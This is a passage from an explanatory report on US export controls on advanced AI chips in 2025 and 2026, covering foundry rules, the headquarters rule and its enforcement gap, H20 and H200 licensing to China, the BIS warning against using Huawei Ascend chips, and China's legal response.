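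The foundry due diligence rule followed a large evasion of the controls. A *foundry* is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. In 2023 and 2024, Huawei used a front company, Sophgo, to obtain millions of processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon before packaging) from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, according to the House Select Committee on China (*Moolenaar*, 2026). The rule requires a foundry to presume that any processor it makes with a process of roughly the 16-nanometre generation or later falls under 3A090.a. The foundry can overcome the presumption if, for example, BIS has approved the designer or an approved packaging company attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

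The presumption determines only how a chip is classified. For most countries, the licence requirement came from the diffusion rule. If TSMC sent dies to an unvetted designer in Singapore, the presumption would put them in 3A090.a, but BIS had promised not to enforce the licence requirement for Singapore. The headquarters rule would apply if the designer had a Chinese parent, but a front company would conceal that. In a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Warren argued that the withdrawal had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the requirement that made it work.

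BIS denied this. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, testified in July 2026 that a foundry supplying a Chinese front company would break the law, but according to Warren he did not confirm that BIS was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement. The law firm Miller & Chevalier described the foundry rule as still in effect. Warren could still be right, because a rule can be in effect and apply to very little. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee, asked BIS in August to issue a clarification. He also noted that many chip companies already seemed to treat the licence requirement as binding, which would have limited the practical damage. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the foundry rule and tightened it in the November 2026 changes.

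The Entity List names specific companies, and exporters usually need a licence to supply them with anything subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods that other companies can buy freely. The list did not automatically cover subsidiaries until September 2025, when BIS extended it to companies at least half owned by listed parties. BIS suspended that change in November 2025, and the suspension runs until January 2027. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of alleged Chinese military companies, which does not by itself create an export licence requirement. Alibaba and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list, which became important when BIS began approving chip exports to China.

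### How the headquarters rule came into doubt

BIS wrote the headquarters rule to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the controls by buying through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In November 2023 it placed the rule in § 744.23 of the EAR, among the controls that depend on the buyer or the use. The rule covered both the most powerful chips, in paragraph 3A090.a, and the weaker ones, in 3A090.b.

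The diffusion rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the .a chips to any country, so BIS no longer needed a separate requirement for Chinese-owned buyers of these chips. It removed the .a chips from § 744.23 and relied on the new worldwide requirement in § 742.6. Baker McKenzie pointed out that the .b chips stayed in § 744.23 because they had no worldwide requirement.

In May 2025 BIS promised not to enforce the diffusion rule. By then, § 742.6 was the only provision that generally required a licence to send an H100 to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Read literally, the promise covered that requirement, so a server maker could ship H100s to the subsidiary without a licence, while the weaker .b chips still needed one. BIS probably did not intend this, but for a year it said nothing publicly to rule out the literal reading.

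On 31 May 2026, BIS wrote in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers dated from 2023, and that it had declined to enforce only the requirements that the diffusion rule introduced. The restriction therefore still applied in every country outside the United States. On 17 June, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covered products containing .a chips, including the servers in which most buyers receive them.

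The guidance left two points unclear. The first, noted by Baker McKenzie, is whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent", which BIS has not settled since the question arose in 2023. The second concerns the Gulf. The diffusion rule had absorbed the 2023 licence requirement for countries such as the UAE, and BIS wrote that it would not enforce the destination-based requirements where the buyer had no headquarters or parent in D:5 or Macau. Read literally, this would exempt an Emirati company in Dubai from the licence requirement. BIS cannot have meant this, since elsewhere in the guidance it treats the countries controlled before 2025 as a separate group, and it continued to license sales to the Gulf.

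### Whether there was a gap, and who used it

BIS issued the guidance after an anonymous memo, "The floodgates have quietly opened", circulated in Washington. Hawkins reported in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* that some Trump officials thought sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad had been legal until the guidance appeared. A BIS official told Bloomberg that such sales had always required a licence and that anyone who had made them without one had broken the law.

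BIS had the better argument on the published text, because the diffusion rule was still in the regulations and these sales therefore legally needed a licence. It was unclear whether the promise not to enforce the rule covered these sales, since the press release made no exception for Chinese-owned buyers.

More seriously, the memo also alleged that in spring 2026 BIS had given a company a written opinion confirming that it needed no licence. The memo offered no evidence, and the BIS official called the claim false. When asked whether the bureau had confirmed the gap in any other written communication, the official said it was reviewing its records. Warren requested all such communications in her July letter.

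Nvidia itself could not have used the gap, because BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter and had done so for Nvidia's and AMD's sales to Chinese customers anywhere in the world. The companies that build Nvidia's and AMD's chips into servers had no such letters. An Nvidia spokesperson told Bloomberg that these partners had always acted as though the restriction applied. Some companies applied for licences to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia, which supports the spokesperson's account for those companies but not for the others.

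Estimates of the sales vary widely and rest on little public evidence. The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), a Reuters story, cited one unnamed industry source who put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had bought them "very likely at scale". Bloomberg reported a few days later that it was unclear whether any sales had occurred. None of these accounts names a buyer, a seller or a shipment.

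BIS allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to go on using, storing, disposing of and servicing their chips until further notice. Without that assurance, an operator that knew its chips had arrived in breach of the rules could have violated General Prohibition 10 just by running them. The think tank FDD (2026) read the passage as letting companies keep chips they had bought without a licence. The passage suggests that BIS thought such chips might exist, though it may only have been reassuring operators as a precaution.

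Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) noted in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that BIS did not define a bona fide operator or say how long the permission would last. The assurance also did not cover the sellers. BIS referred them to voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own violations in the hope of a lower penalty. Crowell & Moring advised companies with possible past violations to consider self-disclosure.

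### The H20 and the share of revenue

The US kept its licence requirement for China throughout, but repeatedly changed which chips it covered and how easily BIS would approve their export. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence for China, as did any other chip that matched its memory or connection speed, two features that 3A090.a and .b do not measure. AMD's comparable chip, the MI308, came under the same kind of restriction.

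The administration reversed course in July 2025 and said it would grant licences for the H20. Commerce Secretary Lutnick justified this on CNBC by saying that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack" (Fortune, 2025). He called the H20 only Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. Another article in Fortune (2025) described the licences as part of a trade bargain in which China loosened its controls on rare earth magnets.

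If selling the H20 served US interests, the government had no need to ask for anything in return, whereas a concession would mean that officials saw some drawback in letting China have the chip. Both considerations could have played a part, but companies can less easily predict a security control that negotiators can trade for magnets than one that depends on a chip's specifications.

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. The arrangement was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids BIS from charging fees for licence applications. Calling the payments voluntary might have answered these objections, but the government published no regulation setting out the terms. The question soon mattered much less in practice, because China discouraged purchases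 and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip that combines the H100's processing power with faster memory. Citing a person familiar with the deliberations, Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reported that Trump had concluded the risk was lower because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market with them.

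BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. For chips below two limits, it replaced the presumption of denial for China and Macau with case-by-case review. The limits are a TPP of 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, and a chip must be below both:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
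| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The B200 belongs to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. AMD's chip is less than one per cent below the limit on processing power, and BIS named it as an example, so officials probably chose the limit with that chip in mind.

To qualify, the chip must already be on sale in the United States. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any US customer's order for any of its advanced chips or take factory capacity away from chips for US users. The exporter must also show that the buyer has adequate physical security and screens its own customers. It must list anyone who will rent the chips remotely and is based in China or six other countries, or has a parent company there. Military and weapons uses remain prohibited.

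Under the volume limit, the total processing power of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of what the seller has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to such customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. US sales count from the date the product first went on sale to the date of the application. The limit is therefore looser for the H200 than it first appears, because past US sales of an older chip still count even if customers have since moved to something better.

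An independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, and must do so in the United States. The test confirms the chip's specifications but cannot establish who will use the chip in China. To determine the user, BIS relies largely on the exporter's certifications and on what the Chinese buyer tells the exporter, although the bureau said it would routinely check the certifications.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for the required testing before sending them to China. The government charges a 25 per cent tariff when they arrive. The tariff raises money from the sales without taxing exports directly, which makes it easier to defend under the Constitution than the H20 arrangement.

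Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia still face a presumption of denial, so BIS could more readily approve H200s for Alibaba in Hangzhou than for Alibaba in Kuala Lumpur. That is hard to justify on security grounds, since the same company would control the chips in both places and US officials can inspect a site in Malaysia more easily than one in China. BIS gave no reason in the rule for treating the two differently.

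### Approvals and actual sales

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to sell more than 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved about 879,000, roughly a quarter. These figures come from licence records that Representative Brian Mast released in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals included chips for four companies on the Pentagon's list: 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

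McGuire argued that these approvals, over 30 per cent of the total, cast doubt on whether Commerce had carried out a serious security review, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The Commerce Department replied that the January rule imposed significant additional security requirements. Approving a company on the Pentagon's list does not in itself break that rule, because the rule uses the EAR's own definition of a military user. The pace of approvals is a better reason to doubt the review. Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

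Far fewer chips reached China than BIS had approved, largely because of Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reported that within days of Trump's announcement, his adviser David Sacks said "they're rejecting our chips". In May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had US permission to buy the H200 but had received none. In July Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few". The following month, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described China's first import approvals. The companies could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips each under their US licences, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Several large internet companies eventually received about 10,000 each.

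Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that it had no current plans to resume and had left such sales out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Around 600,000 H200s were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China, while the Chinese government withheld permission for large-scale imports.

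The stock in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Even at $20,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $12 billion, five times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales earlier or not recorded them yet, or the stock estimate may be too high. In any case, the number of approvals is a poor guide to how much computing power Chinese companies gained on the mainland.

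### One order, five buyers

Suppose a US server maker receives orders for 1,000 H100s from each of five buyers. The servers are for ordinary commercial use, and none of the buyers is on the Entity List. At 15,824 TPP per chip, each order totals about 15.8 million TPP, below the diffusion rule's yearly limit of 26.9 million for small orders.

| Buyer | Older rules, from November 2023 | Diffusion rule as written | Non-enforcement |
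|---|---|---|---|
| Polish company in Poland | No licence | No licence, under the small-order exception | BIS does not enforce the licence requirement |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | No licence | No licence, under the small-order exception | BIS does not enforce the licence requirement |
| Emirati company in the UAE | Licence, presumption of approval | No licence, under the small-order exception | Licence under the 2023 policy |
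| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial | The same, but in dispute until 31 May 2026 |
| Chinese company in China | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial | The same until 15 January 2026, then case-by-case review |

The diffusion rule would have made little difference to the Polish and Malaysian companies for orders of this size. If each had ordered 2,000 chips, each order would have exceeded the small-order limit, so the server maker would have needed a licence, and the chips would have used about 4 per cent of that country's allowance for 2025 to 2027. The decision not to enforce the rule removed that obstacle, though the Malaysian buyer came under a new licence requirement on 19 November 2026.

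Under the diffusion rule, the Emirati company could have bought the chips without the licence it had needed before. The withdrawal in practice restored the earlier licence requirement. The server maker could still have tried to rely on the small-order exception, but a cautious seller would have asked BIS before shipping.

Before 31 May 2026, the outcome for the Malaysian subsidiary depended on how the server maker read BIS's press release. If the server maker applied for a licence, BIS would probably have refused. If it shipped without one, it might have expected no penalty and later learned from the guidance that BIS regarded the sale as a violation.

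The buyer in China benefited most from the January 2026 rule. The H100 is below both limits, so an order could qualify for case-by-case review if the server maker met the other conditions. The chips would have to pass through the United States for testing. The 25 per cent tariff covers only chips with specifications close to those of the H200 or the MI325X, so it would not apply to the H100, whose memory is too slow. The buyer would then need Beijing's permission to import the chips.

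## The warning against using Huawei Ascend chips

On the day BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, it also issued *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10* (2025), a three-page notice warning companies in every country that using advanced Chinese AI chips could break US law. The notice names three Huawei Ascend models, the 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS later softened its press release but kept the guidance, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025).

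General Prohibition 10 works rather like a law against handling stolen goods. Under BIS's *Part 736*, which contains the ten general prohibitions of the EAR, nobody may sell, transfer, export, reexport, finance, order, buy, remove, conceal, store, use, lend, dispose of, transport, forward or "otherwise service" an item connected to an export violation. The ban applies only if the item is subject to the EAR and the person knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. No licence exception can lift the ban.

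BIS used to apply the prohibition mainly to companies that reported their own mistakes, according to *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* by Lichtenbaum (2025), a Covington & Burling lawyer and former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration. For example, a manufacturer that discovered it had shipped a machine without a licence could not repair it until BIS gave permission. In the Huawei chip guidance, BIS applied the same prohibition to a whole class of products, and to people who had no part in making or exporting them.

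### How BIS connects a Chinese chip to US law

The three Huawei models are only examples. The guidance covers any chip that meets the parameters of entry 3A090 if the company that developed or produced it is located or headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or has its ultimate parent there.

Under BIS's foreign direct product rule, an Ascend chip is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of controlled US software or technology, or if it was made in a factory that is itself such a product. BIS says in the guidance that one or both of these conditions probably apply, but does not specify which applies to which chip.

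This is a reasonable assumption for Ascend chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the Chinese foundry SMIC probably makes the 910B on its 7-nanometre process, which is advanced enough to need US-designed tools. The evidence of a violation is stronger for other dies, which Huawei obtained from TSMC through the front company Sophgo. But foreign parts alone do not prove a violation. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Huawei stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mainly from Samsung, but it did so before the United States restricted sales of that memory.

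If US law does cover the chip, somebody probably needed a licence at one or more of these points:

- when the designer sent the design files to the factory;
- when the factory sent the finished chip back to the designer or seller;
- when certain companies on the Entity List took part in making or trading the chip.

The first two points can apply even if both companies are in China. Suppose Huawei sends the design files for a 910C from Shenzhen to a factory in Shanghai. If the files are subject to the EAR, BIS regards this as an in-country transfer, which can need a licence just as an export does. The same is true when the factory hands over the chips.

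Broader versions of the foreign direct product rule apply to companies that BIS has marked with "footnote 1" or "footnote 4" on the Entity List. Huawei is marked with footnote 1. The footnote 1 rule covers a foreign-made item if a company with that mark is a party to the transaction and the item meets a product test much like the one above. The rule sets no minimum computing power, so a Huawei chip too weak to fall under 3A090 could still be subject to the EAR. BIS notes that General Prohibition 10 applies to any such item when a person knows of a violation.

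None of this depends on the diffusion rule, which BIS had just promised not to enforce, because chips bound for China already met the older destination test.

### Whether the named chips meet the thresholds

BIS gives no performance figures in the guidance. The published ones are enough to check two of the three models, by multiplying the advertised 16-bit speed by 16:

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Above 4,800? |
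|---|---:|---:|---|
| 910B, slowest version | 280 | 4,480 | No |
| 910B, next slowest with a published speed | 313 | 5,008 | Yes |
| 910B, fastest version | 400 | 6,400 | Yes |
| 910C | up to 800 | 12,800 | Yes |
| 910D | none published | unknown | unknown |

The 910B figures come from CSET, and the 910C figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. CSET found that Huawei had begun to count the chip's vector units as well as its matrix units, which made the 910B look better compared with its predecessor. Counting both does not inflate the TPP, because the formula adds up all the processing units on a chip.

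The slowest 910B falls below the main threshold, so its status depends on its performance density. The main die of the first-generation Ascend 910 measured 456 square millimetres. If the 910B's die is about the same size, its density is roughly 9.8, well above the 5.92 at which a chip this powerful falls under paragraph 3A090.a. If the die were larger than about 757 square millimetres, the chip would instead fall under paragraph .b, which the guidance also covers.

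Accounts of the 910C differ. CSET found from technical documents that Huawei had planned to double the number of processor cores but later cut the specification back to the level of the 910B. Tom's Hardware later described a finished product with two dies and twice the speed. This later account is more likely to match what Huawei sells, but the chip's total processing performance exceeds 4,800 under either account.

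The 910D was still in development when BIS named it. Samples were due from the factory by mid-2025, according to xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*. Nobody could buy the chip yet, and its performance was not public. General Prohibition 10 allows such a listing because it also covers violations that are about to occur, but BIS must have relied on something other than published data or assumed that Huawei's next chip would be faster than its last.

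### How a public warning creates knowledge

A company that rented or bought Ascend servers in April 2025 could plausibly say that it did not know how Huawei made its chips. Without knowledge of a violation, it did not breach General Prohibition 10. BIS changed this by publishing guidance that told readers there was a "high probability" that making these chips had required a licence. The EAR's definition of knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so, and anyone who goes ahead after reading the warning knows BIS's view. Lichtenbaum concluded that BIS had "effectively ensured" that the knowledge requirement was satisfied.

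BIS's careful wording does not quite match the definition, though. BIS wrote that there was a "high probability" that somebody needed a licence, but only that a violation was *likely*, unless the companies had obtained authorisation. To conclude that a violation took place, the reader must also believe that BIS never granted the licence. That is easy to believe for Huawei, because BIS usually refuses licences for companies on the Entity List, but harder for a Chinese designer that is not on the list.

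Prosecutors have long used the same standard in foreign bribery cases. Carlson and Huneke's *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)* describes a case in which four facts showed that a defendant was aware of a high probability of bribery. He knew that corruption was pervasive in the country and that privatisations there were especially risky, had seen press reports of past corruption by his business partner, and had placed shell companies between the two of them. The first two facts were general, but the others concerned his own deal. A user of Ascend chips who has read the guidance has mostly general information about how China's chip industry works, but BIS has named the model, and the user can see which model is in the server.

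BIS would also have to show that the user knew about the warning or had deliberately avoided learning of it. This would be easy with an international data centre company that employs export lawyers, and harder with a small business in a country where few people follow US regulations. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to the definition of "knowledge" and replacing the phrase "high probability". These changes might have let it argue that any sensible company would have known about the warning, but the old wording is still in force.

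### Supplier checks, testing and penalties

BIS advises anyone who plans to deal with one of these chips to first ask the supplier whether authorisation exists for the transfer of the production technology from the designer to the factory, and for the transfer of the chip from the factory to the designer or another supplier. It does not tell users to ask whether companies on the Entity List were involved, although it names this as a separate reason why a licence may have been needed.

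The advice is hard to follow. A reseller may not know what licences the factory held, and Huawei has little reason to discuss them with customers. If Huawei said it had no licence, the customer would be worse off, because it would then have direct evidence instead of a presumption. BIS issues the licences and could check its own records, but it did not say in the guidance whether it had ever approved any of the three chips.

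Under BIS's *Part 764*, anyone may also notify the bureau's enforcement office of a violation and ask permission to keep using, storing or servicing the item. The request must describe the violation, the items, their value and the people involved, so a foreign company would have to report its own supplier to the US government. If BIS agrees, the activities it has approved no longer count as violations, although sending the item to another country may still need a separate licence.

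Under the guidance's one exemption, BIS will not take action against parties that obtain a chip solely for technical analysis or evaluation, such as destructive testing, to determine what an individual chip can do. This covers a laboratory that buys a 910C and cuts it open to see who made it, but probably not a company that borrows a rack of Ascend servers for a month to decide whether to buy more, because the company is evaluating a purchase and not just a chip. Like the non-enforcement directive, the exemption is a promise about what officials will do and does not make the activity lawful.

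Other users who wilfully violate the EAR face a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can impose civil fines without going to a criminal court, and it can issue an order denying export privileges, which cuts a company off from goods, software and technology subject to the EAR. For a foreign company with no money in the United States, such an order could be a more serious threat than a fine.

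### Renting time on Ascend servers

Suppose a translation company in Thailand rents time on 910C servers from a local data centre operator to run a language model. Neither company has American owners or staff, and both have read the guidance.

The chip has a TPP of up to 12,800, so it meets the parameters of 3A090. It probably relies on enough US technology, in its design software or factory equipment, to be subject to the EAR. Huawei probably needed a licence to have it made, and BIS would normally have refused one. A data centre that uses the chip is storing and using an item that it knows was probably part of a violation, unless it learns otherwise. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) advised that data centres wishing to comply would have to stop using such chips until the supplier confirmed that they were authorised or someone obtained authorisation.

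It is less clear whether the translation company uses the chip. The company only sends text to the data centre and receives text back, so one could argue that the data centre alone uses the chip and then sells the result. But people would ordinarily say that someone who rents a machine by the hour uses it, and BIS does not limit "use" in the guidance to owners or operators.

Lichtenbaum reports that BIS officials have since told industry groups that most activities connected with one of these chips would raise a problem under General Prohibition 10. They gave the example of a company supplying a part that someone else then builds into a server containing a Chinese chip. They would also treat a software update as servicing the chip if the software supports the chip's use. On that view, the translation company is almost certainly covered.

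Lichtenbaum thinks the legal basis for this position is unclear. The supplier in the officials' example sells its own product, not the item involved in the violation, and arguably neither uses nor services the Chinese chip. This objection is convincing for a company that makes cables or cooling fans, but weaker for the translation company, whose own work runs on the chip.

A literal reading of the guidance could reach much further. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek runs its models on Ascend 910C chips, according to reports that xpu.pub calls thinly sourced. If the reports are right, a person in Bangkok who has read the guidance and asks DeepSeek's chatbot a question also causes an Ascend chip to do some work. BIS seems very unlikely to regard this as a violation, but it has published no test for what counts as use. A customer who does not know which chips the provider runs has a better defence,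 unless they avoided asking.

The data centre's bank has a clearer problem, because financing is on the list of banned activities. A bank that knowingly lent money to buy the servers would be in much the same position as the data centre.

### An interpretation or a new presumption

Lawyers disagree about how new this use of the prohibition is. Hughes Hubbard described the document as the "first-ever" guidance on applying General Prohibition 10 to Chinese advanced chips, and drew attention to its presumption of high probability. Lichtenbaum sees it as following a precedent from the war in Ukraine. In March 2022 BIS began publishing a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia in apparent violation of US export controls, and warned that anyone servicing them, in any country, risked a penalty. BIS used the list, which grew to hundreds of aircraft, to inform the whole industry of the violations,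 as it did with the chip guidance.

BIS used the same legal technique for the aircraft and the chips, but the evidence differs. Each aircraft on the list had made a specific flight, and an airline that thought BIS had made a mistake could check. For the chips, BIS names no shipment, factory or date. It infers a violation from how the industry generally works and applies that inference to every chip of a certain power that Chinese companies design.

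Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) likens the guidance to an "is informed" letter, like the one BIS sent Nvidia about the H20, but addressed to an entire industry. This describes the practical effect well, but the regulations let BIS create a licence requirement through such a letter, whereas in the guidance BIS claims only to explain an existing prohibition.

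That claim is largely correct about the text of the rules. The prohibition and the definition of knowledge both date from 1996, and BIS amended neither. Applying the prohibition to foreigners was not new either. In 2005 BIS added a section to the EAR about goods that might have reached Libya illegally during the US embargo, and stated there that the ban on dealing with such goods covered people outside the United States.

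The presumption is harder to describe as mere interpretation. BIS can create a presumption by regulation, as it did four months earlier in the foundry due diligence rule. The corrected text, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), expressly limits that presumption to foundries and packaging companies and lists three ways to overcome it. In the Huawei chip guidance, BIS presumes that a violation has occurred, which is more serious than presuming a chip's classification, and applies this to everyone. The only way it describes to overcome the presumption is to confirm with the supplier that authorisation exists.

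The difference would matter in a contested case, because a regulation can set a presumption for a court to apply, while guidance only gives the agency's opinion. General Prohibition 10 requires an item that is subject to the EAR and a violation connected with it. A published warning from BIS can make people aware of a probable violation but does not prove that one happened. On this reading, BIS would still have to show that the particular chip contained or depended on US technology and that somebody moved it without a licence. Lichtenbaum expects a tougher approach, in which a company may be liable if it cannot show that BIS authorised the chip. No court appears to have decided which reading is correct.

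### Whether a user could rebut the presumption

Crowell & Moring thought users could overcome the presumption, but that doing so would be difficult in practice. The surest way is to present the licences. A user could also try to show that no controlled US software, technology or equipment was used to make the chip. Only the designer and the manufacturer could prove this, and for a chip made on a 7-nanometre process the claim is probably untrue. This defence may become more realistic if Chinese toolmakers replace their US competitors.

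Users of Ascend chips could also base a defence on the date of manufacture. The fastest version of Huawei's first Ascend 910 performs 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 5,120, so it meets the parameters of 3A090 and falls within the general terms of the guidance. But TSMC made the chip openly for Huawei until 2020, when BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei and production had to stop. The operator of a data centre that still runs chips from 2019 could argue that nobody needed a US licence to make them.

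Huawei sold one version of the first-generation Ascend 910 as the "Ascend 910 B", with a space, and later called the second generation the "Ascend 910B". Only the second-generation chip is on BIS's list, but the two names are easy to confuse in a purchase record or an inventory.

### Enforcement against users without US ties

Crowell & Moring noted that the guidance applies to people outside the United States even if their only connection with the country is the US technology that went into the chip. But BIS cannot easily collect a fine from a company with no US assets, or arrest its managers in a country where their conduct is not a crime.

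BIS can, however, stop others from supplying companies that use Ascend chips. Few technology companies do without US products, and the Thai data centre probably uses American software or network equipment even if all its AI chips come from Huawei. BIS could deny it access to those products or put it on the Entity List. To list the company, BIS would only have to find that it acts against US national security or foreign policy interests, without proving a violation or how Huawei made the chips. These measures would least affect companies that buy nothing from the United States and have no plans to, and more Ascend users inside China than outside it fit that description.

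BIS has been more lenient with users in other cases. For Libya, it let people keep using many of the less sensitive goods without a licence, as long as they reported within 90 days how the goods arrived. In May 2026, it let genuine data centre operators keep running US chips that sellers might have supplied to Chinese-owned companies without a licence. The Huawei chip guidance has no similar exception for people who installed Ascend servers before May 2025. BIS has less reason to accommodate these owners because it wants to discourage use of the chips, but many of them bought the chips before it issued any warning.

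No enforcement action against a user of Ascend chips appears to have become public since BIS issued the guidance. This could mean that companies outside China have avoided the chips, that cases are still in progress, or that BIS would rather keep a broad warning than defend it in a contested case. The last explanation is plausible because a company that fought the charges could demand evidence about the individual chips and might persuade a judge to reject the presumption for everyone.

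Crowell & Moring had expected BIS to name more chips, and BIS had promised to update the list as needed. In November 2025 the guidance still named the original three, although Huawei had by then announced a new design, the Ascend 950 series. A chip's absence from the list gives its users little protection, because the guidance covers any Chinese chip that meets the parameters. In its summary of the November 2026 rule, BIS mentions neither Chinese-designed AI chips nor General Prohibition 10.

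## China's response and the position of companies caught between two laws

The Chinese government objected to the guidance on Huawei chips two days after BIS published it. Six days later it warned companies that obeying the guidance could break Chinese law. A company with business in both countries risked a US penalty if it used Huawei's Ascend chips and a Chinese penalty if it stopped using them because of the US guidance.

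### The statements of May and June 2025

US and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva on 10 and 11 May and published a joint statement on 12 May, the day before BIS issued the guidance. Fortune reported that the United States agreed to cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 to 30 per cent, and China cut its own to 10 per cent. China also eased some of its non-tariff countermeasures, and the two sides agreed to keep talking.

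China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) first responded at a press conference on 15 May, according to its transcript (MOFCOM, 2025). A reporter asked about the original US claim that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US rules. The spokesperson, He Yongqian, called the announcement "non-market, unilateral coercion" and promised firm measures to protect Chinese companies. She also took questions about Geneva but did not accuse the United States of breaking the deal reached there. On 16 May the Foreign Ministry responded to both the Ascend warning and BIS's warning about training Chinese AI models on US chips, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop suppression of Chinese tech enterprises, AI industry* (2025).

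On 19 May the Commerce Ministry acknowledged BIS's softer wording but said the "discriminatory nature and market-distorting essence" of the guidance had not changed, CGTN (2025) reported. It now argued that the guidance seriously violated the Geneva consensus, and accused the United States of trying to interfere in how Chinese companies use Chinese chips. The version of its remarks in The Star's *China urges U.S. to cease discriminatory measures* (2025) adds that China would take resolute measures if the harm continued. On 20 May Foreign Minister Wang Yi complained to the president of the Asia Society, a US non-profit, of an attempt at "a complete blockade on China's chips", according to Bishop's *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"; Golden Dome; Rare Earths* (2025).

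On 21 May, the ministry warned that anyone who implemented the US measures or helped to do so "will risk violating" Chinese laws, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, as translated in *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips* (Wang, 2025). It also appealed to other governments, arguing that the guidance deprived their countries of the right to develop advanced chips, according to Xinhua's *China calls U.S. attempt to ban Chinese chips "unilateral bullying and protectionism"* (2025).

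The ministry said only that the US measures *may* constitute discriminatory restrictions, according to the passage translated in Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War*. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law applies only to discriminatory measures, so the ministry had threatened to use the law without formally deciding that it applied.

A day later, Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yongqian said the US was abusing export controls, violating "international law and the basic norms of international relations" and endangering China's development interests (MOFCOM, 2025). These phrases closely follow the legal conditions for Chinese countermeasures, so the ministry was probably laying the groundwork for such measures.

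On 2 June the ministry said that US measures had undermined the Geneva consensus. It listed the chip guidance first, before a halt to sales of chip design software and the revocation of Chinese students' visas. It added that the measures violated an understanding the two presidents had reached by telephone on 17 January, according to Xinhua's *U.S. seriously undermines consensus reached during talks in Geneva* (2025).

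The accusation about Geneva is weak if one reads the joint statement literally, because the United States had promised to lower tariffs but had made no commitment on export controls. But China had promised to lift non-tariff measures as well as tariffs, and it could reasonably complain that Washington had added a new non-tariff measure within a day. The two governments met again in London on 9 and 10 June and agreed on a framework for carrying out the Geneva terms. In early July the United States lifted its restrictions on chip design software, but BIS kept the Huawei chip guidance.

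### How the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law works

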